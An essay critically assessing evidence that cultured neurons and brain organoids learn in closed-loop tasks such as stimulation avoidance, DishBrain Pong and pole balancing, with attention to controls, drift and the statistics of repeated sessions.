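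After a simulated network had adapted to the swapped signals, Chao and colleagues swapped them back, and the animal recovered again. The synapses settled into a new arrangement instead of returning to the old one. This is evidence against the idea that the stimulation could push the network in only one direction, but it comes from a single run, and Chao and colleagues give no success rate for the second recovery. With living cultures, an experimenter could train some to steer left and others to steer right, with live feedback for both. Stimulation that merely pushed every culture the same way would shift both groups together. Church's asymmetry would not arise, because this design has no yoked partners.

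A cockroach can pass even a reversal test without remembering which leg position is safe. If it moves its leg whenever it gets a shock and otherwise keeps it still, the leg will end up wherever the shocks stop, whether the experimenter requires lifting or lowering. To rule this out, the experimenter has to put the leg back where it started and see whether the insect finds the safe position faster the second time. Willner's insects were no faster in the lowering task, where the old leg position gave them no advantage.

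## Cultures that learn to switch off their stimulation

A culture of neurons could settle much as that cockroach's leg does, with electrical pulses disturbing it until they happen to stop. But in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, Lana Sinapayen, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami at the University of Tokyo argue that a well-known rule for how synapses change will strengthen whatever firing ends the stimulation. By contrast, under Shahaf and Marom's stimulus regulation principle, the end of stimulation only leaves the network as it is. In *Neural Autopoiesis*, Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020) then reported experiments on cultures of about 100 rat neurons.

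### How the end of a stimulus can strengthen a response

The rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the neuron on the sending side of a synapse fires shortly before the neuron on the receiving side, the synapse gets stronger. If it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. In one version that Masumori and colleagues simulated, the change in strength for two spikes d milliseconds apart is

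+0.95ᵈ if the sending neuron fires first

−0.95ᵈ if the receiving neuron fires first.

Each extra millisecond between the spikes makes the change 5% smaller. The change is 0.77 at 5 milliseconds and less than 0.01 at 100 milliseconds.

Now suppose that an experimenter stimulates an input neuron every 10 milliseconds and that the neuron fires at each pulse. If we count only neighbouring spikes, the following happens:

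1. An output neuron happens to fire 5 milliseconds after a pulse. The synapse from the input neuron to the output neuron gains 0.77.
2. If this firing has no effect on the stimulation, the next pulse makes the input neuron fire 5 milliseconds after the output neuron. The synapse loses 0.77 and is back where it started.
3. If the firing ends the stimulation, the next pulse never comes and the synapse keeps its gain.
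4. When the stimulation returns, the stronger synapse makes the output neuron more likely to fire after a pulse. The stimulation ends sooner, and the synapse gains again.

If the output neuron's firing starts the stimulation instead, the input neuron fires just after the output neuron. The synapse then weakens, and the output neuron fires less often.

Other models of learning in such networks add a signal like dopamine, which reaches every synapse at once after a success. Here, changes in each synapse depend only on when its own two neurons fire. The end of the pulses acts as a reward, but the network doesn't need a separate signal to indicate success.

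In *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, 18 of 20 simulated networks of 100 neurons learned to end their stimulation by firing in one output zone while a second stayed fairly quiet. However, the firing rates of the two zones rose equally, and the zones fired at different moments. To make the rates diverge, the researchers had to both suppress network-wide bursts and stimulate almost the whole network whenever the second zone fired.

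They also connected a simulated network to a robot in a square arena, with sensors that stimulated the network near a wall. By the end of training, the robot spent 43% of its time within range of a wall. They compared this with two conditions in which stimulation didn't depend on the robot's position. The robot spent 64% of its time within range of a wall when stimulation was strong and constant, and over 80% when it matched the average amount in the closed loop. The strong stimulation led to less time near walls because it made the robot steer at random, which sometimes took it away from the wall, so some avoidance is possible without learning.

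### A hundred neurons and a wall

Masumori and colleagues worked with three cultures of 47 to 110 cells, whereas Shahaf and Marom's had at least 10,000. With so few cells, the array could record nearly every neuron separately. The culture controlled a virtual robot that moved along a line between two walls. At a wall, the software sent one pulse a second to two or ten input neurons. If more than five of ten chosen output neurons fired 20 to 40 milliseconds after a pulse, the robot turned round and the pulses stopped. In a doctoral thesis, *Homeostasis by Action, Prediction, Selection in Embodied Neural Networks*, Masumori adds that the robot then took five minutes to reach the other wall and that each experiment had ten of these cycles. In the open-loop condition, the pulses stopped at random, whatever the neurons did.

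The score was the reaction time, from the start of the pulses to the robot's turn. Masumori counted an experiment as a success if the average over the last three cycles was at least 30% lower than over the first three. All six closed-loop experiments succeeded, compared with one of six in the open loop. If success were equally likely in both conditions, a result this favorable to the closed loop would occur about once in 132 times. This calculation assumes the experiments were independent, but some of them shared a culture.

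The open-loop reaction times are also hard to interpret. If the robot turned when the pulses stopped, a random process set the reaction time and the neurons could not improve it. A fairer measure would be how soon the output neurons first met the target, which Pimashkin and colleagues used for their open-loop recordings.

The recordings of individual neurons are better evidence. In the closed loop, the output neurons began to fire more in the 20-to-40-millisecond window, but their firing over the whole stimulation period did not change significantly. In the open loop, neither measure changed significantly. This counts against a general rise in excitability, which could have explained Pimashkin and colleagues' results. The stopping rule exaggerates the increase somewhat, because each cycle ends with a successful pulse, which makes up a larger share of a shorter cycle.

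A second task used a real robot, 5 centimetres across, in a 60-centimetre square arena. The system stimulated two input neurons more often as the robot got closer to a wall. Firing in the output neurons slowed the wheels, and enough firing reversed them. Masumori and colleagues ran six experiments on three cultures and lost one to a technical fault. Reaction times fell by at least 30% in two of the remaining five, and the other three failed. Masumori suspects that bursts interfered. The cultures also improved more if they started with more fast connections between input and output neurons, though five experiments are too few to establish this. The researchers report no open-loop condition for this task, so the two successes could be due to drift.

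### When the pulses kept coming

In some of the open-loop experiments, and in all three failures with the real robot, the cultures responded less and less to the pulses. The input neurons still fired as much as before in the 50 milliseconds after each pulse, but the other neurons fired less in the 200 milliseconds after it. Masumori and colleagues conclude that the synapses from the input neurons had weakened. Temporary exhaustion of the synapses is less likely, because it usually follows rapid stimulation, and these responses shrank over more than 20 minutes of low-rate stimulation.

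The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper gives p = 0.012 for six open-loop experiments and p = 0.023 for the three failures, using a test that compares each experiment's start with its end. The exact two-sided version of this test cannot give a value below 0.031 with six pairs, or below 0.25 with three. The weaker responses may also have caused the failures rather than resulted from them, because a culture that drifted towards weaker responses would have steered the robot badly.

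To explain the weakening, the team changed the plasticity rule in their simulation so that its weakening effect was slightly stronger and lasted slightly longer than its strengthening effect. The synapses from the input neurons then strengthened when the network could end the stimulation and weakened when it could not. When the rule's two effects were equal, the synapses strengthened in both conditions. These simulations used 100 pulses a second, and the team calculated that, for a pair of neurons, the result needs at least about 20. They acknowledge that this conflicts with what they saw in cultures at one pulse a second.

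The account of learning has the same problem. At one pulse a second, the next pulse comes far too late to undo the synapse's gain, so the gain remains whether or not the stimulation continues. The network's own activity might make the input neurons fire again sooner, but the last pulse of a cycle would set off that activity too. So in its simple form, the rule does not explain why stopping the pulses should affect these cultures.

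The weakening also makes the open loop a poor baseline. Uncontrollable shocks left Willner's yoked cockroaches worse at learning than fresh insects, and uncontrollable pulses may have reduced these cultures' responses. If so, some of the gap between the two conditions could come from a decline in the open loop. A comparison with cultures that received only a few test pulses would show how much of the gap this decline explains.

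### A system that improves without learning

Even with a neutral baseline, a system can do better in a closed loop than in an open one without learning anything. Imagine a system with one good state and one bad state. An experimenter stimulates it only in the bad state, and the stimulation jostles it, so it leaves that state at a rate of 0.20 per minute. In the good state nothing disturbs it, and it leaves at 0.05 per minute. In the long run, moves in the two directions have to balance. If g is the share of time in the good state,

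0.20 × (1 − g) = 0.05 × g

g = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%.

The system therefore receives stimulation 20% of the time. Now deliver the same amount regardless of its state. It leaves either state at the same average rate, 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 per minute, so it spends half its time in each. If a large number of these systems all start in the bad state, the share in the good state changes as follows:

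| Minutes from the start | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 57% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 40% |
| 20 | 79% | 48% |
| Long run | 80% | 50% |

The system follows the same rules at the end as at the beginning and contains no representation of a goal, even though its results look like a learning curve next to a control that does worse. For much the same reason, sand on a vibrating plate collects along the lines that stay still. A replay control would not expose the problem, because the recorded stimulation soon becomes unrelated to the system's current state, and the share in the good state again settles at 50%.

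The simulated robot could have avoided walls partly in this way, since stimulation near a wall made it steer at random. Neither open-loop condition can measure this effect, because both removed the link between stimulation and position. A closed-loop run with plasticity switched off, like the one Chao and colleagues included, would measure it. Still, the timing suggests that the network learned something. The robot could cross the arena in about a second, so random steering should have had its full effect almost at once, but the closed-loop robots only began to improve clearly after about 400 seconds.

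Falling reaction times are also harder to explain with the model, because the system takes five minutes on average to leave the bad state, whether it is the first time or the tenth. But suppose the two states are arrangements of a culture's synapses rather than positions of a robot. In the good arrangement, the output neurons respond quickly and the pulses stop, while in the bad one the neurons respond slowly and the pulses continue. The pulses would then move cultures out of the bad arrangement, and reaction times would fall from cycle to cycle. The synapses would have changed only by chance, without the strengthening that Sinapayen and her colleagues propose.

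### Tests that would tell the difference

The model would fail a retention test. Without stimulation, the share in the good state falls from 80% to 61% in ten minutes and is close to 50% after half an hour. The cultures kept their fast reactions through the five-minute rests between cycles, but these rests are too short to be informative, because a system that starts one in the good state still has an 80% chance of being there at the end.

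*Designing a Robotic Platform Controlled by Cultured Neural Cells*, an early report by Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues (2015), comes closest to a longer test. An hour after a ten-minute session with the real robot, a culture's firing still differed from its firing before the session. They called the result preliminary, and it concerns the culture's activity, not the robot's behaviour. Without a measure of how much firing drifts over a similar period, we can't tell whether the session caused the difference.

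Training the culture again after the improvement has gone would be a more revealing test. The model system would again take five minutes on average to leave the bad state, whereas a culture that kept some trace of its training should improve faster the second time. The published experiments did not include this test.

Reversing the mapping is also a useful test, but adjustment alone is not evidence of learning. If the experimenter starts to stimulate the good state and leaves the bad one alone, the model system adjusts even though it does not learn. Within three minutes it is more likely than not to be in the newly quiet state, and it eventually spends 80% of its time there. The experimenter therefore has to look for an effect of the earlier training, such as a slower start than in an untrained culture because the old response interferes, or faster adjustment with each new reversal. Masumori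 predicts that a robot whose sensors stimulate the network when nothing is in front of it would learn to seek out objects, but did not run the experiment. The model also predicts that the robot would seek out objects, but without learning.

### Is avoidance a goal?

Yaron and colleagues list the culture experiments among studies of goal-directed behaviour. Masumori goes further and calls stimulation avoidance a primitive intrinsic motivation, and perhaps the origin of an agent's ability to like or dislike things.

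The best argument for this view is that the same tendency can produce very different behaviour. In 2016 Masumori and colleagues connected a simulated network of 1,000 neurons to Alter, a humanoid robot in a Tokyo museum. When visitors were near, they stimulated the network until the robot raised a hand, and it came to raise one about 70% of the time. They also stimulated the network whenever the arms strayed from their commanded positions, and the movements became smoother. Networks may also have more than one way to reduce a stimulus's effects. In *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), simulated networks learned to predict a stimulus and so suppress their response to it. A system that achieves the same result in several ways looks more goal-directed than one with a single fixed reflex.

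The network's tendency to avoid stimulation comes from the shape of its plasticity rule, not from learning. Masumori points out that a mirror-image rule would make a network seek stimulation. A culture could learn only a way of ending the pulses. The tendency can still be called a goal in some minimal sense, since a rat does not learn to be hungry either. But a rat can learn that pellets are food and that a lever brings pellets, and then combine the two facts. On the Tokyo group's account, training only strengthens a path from input neurons to output neurons. The output neurons would therefore keep responding for a while even if their firing no longer stopped the pulses, which is a habit by the standards of animal psychology.

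Masumori and colleagues also define avoidance rather broadly. They call it avoidance by action when a culture ends the pulses, but they also count it as avoidance when the culture fails to end them and its response weakens. A weaker response is a failure if the supposed goal is to stop the pulses, but both outcomes serve the goal if it is to keep the rest of the network undisturbed. Cutting off all input would serve that second goal too, and *Learning by stimulation avoidance* concedes that a network of this kind could end up doing so.

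To test whether a culture has learned more than a habit, researchers could train it to stop the pulses with either of two responses, then make its preferred response stop working. A culture with only a habit would keep producing that response until the synapses weakened, while one acting to end the pulses should soon switch to the response that still worked, faster than an untrained culture could learn it.

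## Neurons that played Pong

The Tokyo cultures needed only one response, whatever the pulses signalled. In Pong, the right response depends on the signal, because the paddle must go up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Eytan knew of no culture that had learned two input-output relations at once, so a clear success at Pong would be an advance. Kagan and colleagues called their system DishBrain.

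### One rally in DishBrain

The mouse cultures began with about 800,000 cells from the cortex of embryos, and most of the human ones with about a million cells grown from stem cells. On the chip, 1,024 electrodes recorded activity and eight delivered pulses. The team fixed in advance which parts of the chip would count as motor region 1 and motor region 2. In a 20-minute session, each rally went as follows:

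1. The software pulses one of the eight sensory electrodes. The choice of electrode signals the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulses speed up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approaches.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts the spikes in the two motor regions. The paddle moves up if region 1 is more active and down if region 2 is.
3. If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, and the rally continues.
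4. If the paddle misses, pulses at twice the voltage arrive at random electrodes and random moments for four seconds. After a four-second pause, the ball sets off again in a random direction.

The software made two adjustments outside the culture. It rescaled the activity of both motor regions towards a common target, because a culture that was naturally more active in one region would drive the paddle to one edge and keep it there. It also had to ignore its own pulses, which the recording electrodes can pick up as if they were spikes. In an early pilot study, the control chips had seemed to play, and the team suspected that this was the cause. Their first filter was unreliable. The final one discarded all motor recordings whenever the software sent a pulse.

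The task is easy for a computer. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* points out that a programmer could write the whole strategy as a single conditional statement. The task is difficult for a culture because nothing in its wiring links the "ball above" electrodes to the "paddle up" cells.

### Why random pulses might teach

DishBrain has no food and no chemical signal for success. Kagan and colleagues expected learning anyway because of the free energy principle, a theory that their co-author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, developed. It holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings will tend to keep its inputs predictable. The surprise of an input is

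surprise = −log₂ P(input),

where P is the probability of that input under the system's own model of the world. If a pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its location carries 3 bits of surprise. If all eight always pulse together, the location carries none.

Calculating surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of an input, which is usually impractical. According to the theory, the system instead reduces a quantity that is easier to handle:

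free energy = surprise + error in the system's estimate of what caused the input.

The error is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise, and reducing free energy limits surprise. A system can reduce it by improving its model or by acting to make its inputs fit the model. Friston's theory calls the probabilities in the model "beliefs", though nobody has to be aware of them. No model can predict random pulses, so the culture can reduce free energy only by acting. It should settle into activity that prevents the pulses, which in this game means hitting the ball.

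Ordinary synaptic plasticity is a simpler explanation. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that the rapid pulses after a hit may stabilise synapses, while the random pulses after a miss disrupt them. Cognitive Wonderland describes a similar process, in which plasticity strengthens connections between cells that repeatedly fire together. Random pulses produce no consistent pattern to strengthen, so the network drifts until its input becomes more regular. If so, the culture could improve without a model of the game or a preference for predictable input. It could even resemble the two-state system that improves without learning, with misses causing the disturbance.

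The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because hits and misses differed in more than predictability. A hit brought ten pulses at every electrode within a tenth of a second. A miss brought about 20 stronger pulses, spread over four seconds and followed by a pause. To isolate predictability, an experimenter could follow each miss with the same strong pulses, but in the same pattern every time. If the cultures learned just as well, that would count against the free energy explanation.

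Kagan and colleagues did look for surprise in the cultures' own activity, using the entropy of their firing as a stand-in. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. But in a later experiment, where some cultures got silence after a miss, entropy per spike rose even more after silence, although those cultures improved less. The way the team calculated it may be to blame. They took the probability p of a spike in each 100-millisecond window, computed

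H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and divided by the number of spikes. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, H(p) falls from 1 to 0.47, but H(p)/p rises from 2 to 4.7. A culture that simply fires less when the pulses stop would therefore appear more "surprised". Kagan and colleagues call their entropy results supportive but not conclusive.

### The first experiment

The team compared human and mouse cultures with three controls over 399 sessions. The first control was a chip with no cells, where electrical noise moved the paddle. The second was a set of rest sessions, in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation. The third was a computer simulation that moved the paddle at random. The main score was the average number of hits per rally. An ace was a rally with no hits, and a long rally had more than three.

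| Group | Sessions | Independent units | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, minutes 6–20 | Aces, minutes 6–20 | Long rallies, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cultures | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.67 | 1.13 | 48% | 10.6% |
| Mouse cultures | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.78 | 1.02 | 50% | 12.2% |
| No cells | 80 | 6 chips | 0.90 | 0.87 | 53% | 9.3% |
| Cultures at rest | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.77 | 0.82 | 57% | 8.7% |
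| Simulation | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.83 | 0.80 | 56% | 8.3% |

Only the living cultures that received stimulation improved significantly, with p-values of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the human cultures and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the mouse cultures. The improvement was modest, though. A rally of r hits ends with one miss, so the paddle hits roughly r/(r + 1) of the balls that reach it. This share rose from 40% to 53% for the human cultures and from 44% to 50% for the mouse cultures, and stayed at about 47% for the chips without cells.

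Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In the later period, it was 0.83 for human cultures and 0.55 for mouse cultures, each compared with cell-free chips. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human session would beat a randomly chosen cell-free one about 72% of the time, and a mouse session about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

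Several results fit less well. The human cultures started well below the cell-free chips (g = 0.63, p = 0.001), and half of their later improvement only brought them up to the chips' starting level. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cultures may have been exploring when they first encountered the game. But 11 cultures played 138 sessions, so in more than nine in ten sessions the culture had already played before. The paper also describes the human cultures as significantly worse than the mouse cultures at the start, but its supplementary table gives p = 0.08.

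Neither kind of culture beat the empty chips on every measure. The human cultures had fewer aces in the later period but not significantly more long rallies (p = 0.48). The mouse cultures had more long rallies but not significantly fewer aces (p = 0.13).

The controls rule out more paddle movement as the explanation. The simulation moved its paddle about 50% farther than the cultures did but played no better. Overall firing also stayed steady during play, which counts against a gradual rise in excitability.

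Drift is harder to rule out. The rest sessions are the natural baseline for it, but they may be too short. In the DishBrain data that Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, rest sessions lasted only ten minutes, half as long as the games. If the same is true here, the baseline can't show how much drift to expect in the second half of a game.

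It is also unclear whether the cultures learned the two relations that Pong requires. During play, activity in the sensory area became more closely correlated with activity in both motor regions, but that could happen if signals spread more strongly everywhere. One motor region also fired without the other more often than at rest. Good play would need this, but it does not show that the right region fired for the right signal. A more direct test would measure how often the paddle moved towards the ball, separately for balls above and below it, and check whether both rates rose.

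### Sessions or cultures?

The p-values depend on treating every session as independent evidence. The main comparison has 394 error degrees of freedom, which is the 399 sessions minus the five groups. Yet each human culture supplied about 12 or 13 sessions, and a culture with well-placed connections may do well in most of them. If n sessions come from cultures with m sessions each, and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same culture, the effective number of independent observations is about

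n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ, the correlation between sessions from the same culture, is 0.2, the 138 human sessions carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they carry as much as 11, one for each culture. Kagan and colleagues do not report ρ, but their published test statistics allow a rough correction. The human cultures' improvement over time would have a p-value of about 0.015 even with ρ = 1. The mouse cultures' improvement would have a p-value of about 0.008 with ρ = 0.2 and about 0.10 with ρ = 1.

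The comparison between mouse cultures and empty chips is more fragile. Its p-value would rise from 0.003 to about 0.06 with a correlation of only 0.2. The evidence for the paper's suggestion that human neurons outperform mouse neurons is even weaker, because the reported p-value was already 0.046 and the human cells came from just two stem-cell lines. For a claim about cultures in general, the culture is the right unit of analysis. The team could have averaged each culture's sessions before comparing groups, or used a statistical model that gives each culture its own typical score.

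The experimenters also did not randomise the experiments, reasoning that their own biases could not influence a controlled environment. But randomisation also protects against other problems, such as one condition happening to get the healthier cultures.

### Taking the feedback away

The second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what followed a hit or miss. Cultures played three sessions a day for three days. In the stimulus condition, they received the ordinary feedback. In the silent condition, hits produced no special signal, and misses produced only a pause before the ball restarted in a random direction. In the no-feedback condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle without interrupting play, and the sensory electrodes kept signalling its position.

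To allow for differences between cultures, the team scored each session as a percentage above the matching rest level. The last two rows of the table come from a separate comparison with chips that had no neurons.

| What was on the chip | Feedback | Hits per rally above rest level, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Ordinary | 43% |
| Neurons | Silence after a miss | 21% |
| Neurons | None, and no restart | 8% |
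| Electrically inactive kidney cells | Ordinary game | 19% |
| No cells | Ordinary game | 14% |

Only the cultures with ordinary feedback improved significantly during a session. In the later period they were well ahead of the no-feedback group (g = 0.85) and moderately ahead of the silent group (g = 0.40). The silent group was slightly ahead of the no-feedback group (g = 0.32, p = 0.027).

Kagan and colleagues say this last difference fits the free energy principle. Silence is predictable, but a miss still leads to a random restart, so missing remains less predictable than hitting. The rows without neurons make this explanation doubtful. Relative to rest, kidney cells that cannot fire did almost as well as the silent group, and an empty chip did better than living cultures without feedback. Something about the game itself, such as pulses leaking into the recordings, must raise scores above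 the rest level. The result for ordinary feedback is better supported, since a separate set of neural cultures scored 45% above rest, well above both the kidney cells and the empty chips.

The no-feedback condition is supposed to be the open loop, but it removed the signal after a hit, the random pulses after a miss, the pause and the restart all at once. Removing the restart affects how the game plays out, because a ball that never restarts follows a regular path, and a sluggish paddle may repeatedly meet or miss it at the same places.

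The amount of stimulation also differed between conditions. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that cultures averaged about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session. Each miss was followed by eight seconds of random pulses and pause, so the ball signal was off for about nine minutes in total. Without feedback, it ran for the full 20 minutes. Masumori and colleagues' cultures responded less and less to pulses that they could not stop, so the no-feedback cultures may have declined for a similar reason. The silent cultures had regular breaks, which alone might explain why they did slightly better.

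The loop may still have been partly closed. If the sensory electrodes signalled the ball's position relative to the paddle, as the paper's methods section describes, then moving the paddle changed which electrode pulsed. But hits and misses had no special consequence for the cultures.

A replay control would address most of these problems, but no culture in the study received one. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about the closed loop are tentative because stimulation statistics differed between conditions. For future work, they propose decoupling stimulation from the game or lengthening the delay between the neurons' activity and its effect.

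The experimenter could also swap the two signals, so that a hit brings random pulses and a miss brings predictable ones. Under the free energy principle, cultures should then learn to avoid the ball. If the stimulation only made cultures generally more active or better organised, play should improve with either arrangement. If cultures came to play worse than an empty chip after the swap, that would be strong evidence that the consequences of a hit shaped their behaviour, though a habit or the two-state system could produce the same result.

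### Starting again each day

The cultures' improvement did not reliably carry over from one day to the next. Kagan and colleagues say the cultures appeared to relearn the game in each session, and there was no significant difference between the three days of the second experiment. The researchers think this is unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory.

The improvement may also have been temporary. Stimulation could push a network into a state that happens to suit the game, and that state could fade once the pulses stop. The Pong experiments measured play only while the game was running, so they do not show whether the improvement would last the hour or so that Wagenaar and colleagues require.

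The daily averages also do not show that the cultures relearned faster by the third day, although a difference of a minute or two might not be visible in averages over 15 minutes.

### The argument over "sentience"

According to the paper's title, the neurons "exhibit sentience", and that word drew more attention than the controls did. In a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) challenged the paper's central claim that a layer of cortical neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. They described a widespread negative reaction among scientists and argued that it was legitimate. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the others commented on drafts and signed it.

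In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) reply that they meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. Their original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compare this with the technical use of "surprise" in the free energy literature, and note that researchers have published at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They deny that they set out to oversell the work, but concede that their introduction left out earlier studies the critics had named, which they attribute to lack of space. They propose that future papers include glossaries.

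On that definition, any culture that adapted to its input was sentient, so the claim of sentience adds nothing to the claim of learning. Most readers take the word to mean a capacity to feel, for which the paper offers no evidence. The critics therefore have a good case against the title, but their objection to it does not affect the gameplay data. The reply contains no new data on learning and does not address the missing replay control.

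Some outside experts accepted the result but rejected the label. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in October 2022 found it unsurprising that the cells adapted, but called what they did "simple" circuit responses. The NESS (2022), a science blog, accepted that predictable stimulation had reinforced certain firing patterns, but described Pong as only one of many ways to picture the network's inputs and outputs.

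The term "goal-directed" has a similar problem. Under the free energy principle, every system that maintains itself keeps surprise low, so avoiding surprise cannot distinguish a culture with a learned goal from one with a reflex. The Pong experiments compared groups under different feedback, which tests Heyes and Dickinson's contingency criterion only indirectly, and they did not test the value criterion.

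### Cultures against algorithms

Khajehnejad and colleagues, several of whom work at Cortical Labs, later used DishBrain recordings to test whether the cultures learned quickly compared with AI. They trained 150 networks with each of three well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms: Deep Q Network, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) and Proximal Policy Optimization. Each network got 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a session.

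The cultures reached more hits per rally than all three algorithms, and only the cultures improved significantly on that measure. But the algorithms overtook them after tens of thousands of rallies. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that the cultures make better use of limited experience.

How much this means depends on the opponents. These algorithms normally train on far more than 70 games, so the test catches them when they have barely started. The information they received also matters. The researchers tried three kinds of input:

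- A 40 × 40 image showing the difference between the last two frames. Khajehnejad and colleagues say that this format noticeably worsened all the algorithms' performance.
- The change in the coordinates of the ball and paddle since the previous frame. This says how they moved but not where they are.
- The ball's position alone, in a coarse form meant to resemble the signal to the cultures. This leaves out the position of the paddle.

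A player that knows the ball's position but not the paddle's cannot tell whether to move up or down. If the cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, they had the information that makes the game easy. A2C, given only the ball's position, still finished with significantly more long rallies than the human cultures. A fairer comparison would be with a small algorithm that receives the relative position and adjusts a few weights quickly.

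The human cultures also had the largest relative improvement, but a low starting score inflates this measure. In the original experiment, they went from 0.67 to 1.13 hits per rally, a rise of 68%. If they had started at 0.90, as the empty chips did, and still reached 1.13, the rise would have been 25%.

Khajehnejad and colleagues found in the recordings that correlations between parts of the network grew from the first two minutes of a game to the last two, but found no such change at rest. Games lasted twice as long as rest sessions, so the networks had more time to change. The cultures at rest also received no stimulation, so the comparison cannot show that feedback, rather than stimulation alone, caused the reorganisation. Comparing the ordinary game with a replay of the same length would be more informative.

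### The search for a replication

*Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* (2026) uses a new method to look for differences between successful and unsuccessful learning in DishBrain recordings. It appears to re-examine existing recordings, since its totals of 24 cultures and 437 sessions match those given by Khajehnejad and colleagues. As of December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the Pong experiment with new cultures.

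In another laboratory, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi connected a water-filled polymer gel with no cells in it to a simulated game of Pong (*Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, 2024). According to Popular Science's *A lifeless hydrogel blob can play Pong*, the gel's accuracy improved by up to about 10% and peaked after 20 minutes. Strong told SciTechDaily that the team had shown memory in the gel but had not yet shown learning.

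## Pole balancing, Doom and grid navigation: which part of a mixed system learned

In the Pong experiments, the software followed fixed rules, so any learning had to happen in the cells. Bakkum's training algorithm, by contrast, kept track of which pulses had worked. Several recent systems also pair living neurons with software that learns. When one of these systems improves, the neurons may have learned, the software may have learned to make better use of unchanged neurons, or the researchers may have found settings that happened to suit the task.

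### Balancing a pole

A brain organoid is a ball of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. It is smaller than a peppercorn and, unlike a dissociated culture, it grows in three dimensions. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, put mouse organoids on electrode arrays and connected them to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The task is like balancing a ruler on an open palm. The cart has to keep moving under the pole, and small mistakes grow quickly. Each attempt, or episode, goes as follows:

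1. Two input neurons receive pulses at a rate that depends on the pole's angle. Both get about 1.1 pulses a second when the pole is upright. When it leans 16 degrees, one gets about 8.9 and the other about 0.8.
2. Every 200 or 300 milliseconds, the software compares the firing of two output neurons and pushes the cart left or right, with a force that depends on the difference.
3. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 16 degrees.
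4. If the last five episodes were shorter on average than the last 20, the software sends a 300-millisecond training burst. Otherwise it sends nothing.

An organoid typically controlled the cart for 15 minutes and then rested for 45. The training bursts came only between episodes and went to neurons other than the input and output neurons, so they could not move the cart directly. Any benefit had to come from their after-effect on the tissue.

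A small reinforcement-learning algorithm chose where to send the bursts. It kept a value V for each training electrode and updated it after every episode:

V ← V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E.

R is how long the pole stayed up. E is 1 for an electrode the software has just used for the first time, and it shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, over later episodes without that electrode. Suppose an electrode has a value of 10 and the episode after its burst scores 30. Its value rises to 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16. The software picks electrodes in proportion to their values, so this electrode's chance of being picked is now 1.6 times that of an unused electrode whose value is still 10.

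Robbins and colleagues set a standard for success by simulating controllers that pushed the cart at random. They called a 15-minute cycle proficient if its 90th-percentile episode lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a mark based on the top 1% of results from the best random controller.

| Condition | Training burst | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | Five electrodes in random order | 68 | 4.4% |
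| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | Two electrodes chosen by value | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | Two electrodes chosen by value | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) compares 46% for adaptive training with 4.5% for random training. This comparison overstates the effect of choosing the electrodes well, because the 46% comes from experiments that used only adaptive training, and no organoid received only random training. In the alternating experiments, the figures were 22.8% for adaptive training (about 21 of 92 cycles) and 4.4% for random training (about 3 of 68), which is still a large difference (p = 0.001).

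The cause of the difference is less clear. The random bursts used five electrodes and the adaptive ones used two, so pairs may work better than sequences of five. A control with randomly chosen pairs would have settled this. The p-value also treats all 432 cycles as independent, but they came from fewer than 20 organoids, whose performance rose and fell over periods of several hours.

### What the organoid kept and what the software kept

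After the 45-minute rest, performance was back at baseline. Wagenaar and colleagues require plasticity to last about an hour, so the improvement did not meet their criterion. Ash Robbins describes the improvement as short-term learning that shifts an organoid from one state to another.

While it lasted, though, the change was in the tissue, because the software's rules for turning angles into pulses and spikes into pushes stayed the same. In one organoid that Robbins and colleagues present as representative, the pushes had no clear relation to the pole's angle early in a cycle, but later they changed direction around the upright position. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks*, drugs that block AMPA and NMDA receptors abolished the improvement. NMDA receptors are involved in plasticity, but AMPA receptors carry much of the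 ordinary signalling between neurons. The result therefore shows that the improvement depended on working synapses, but not whether the synapses themselves changed.

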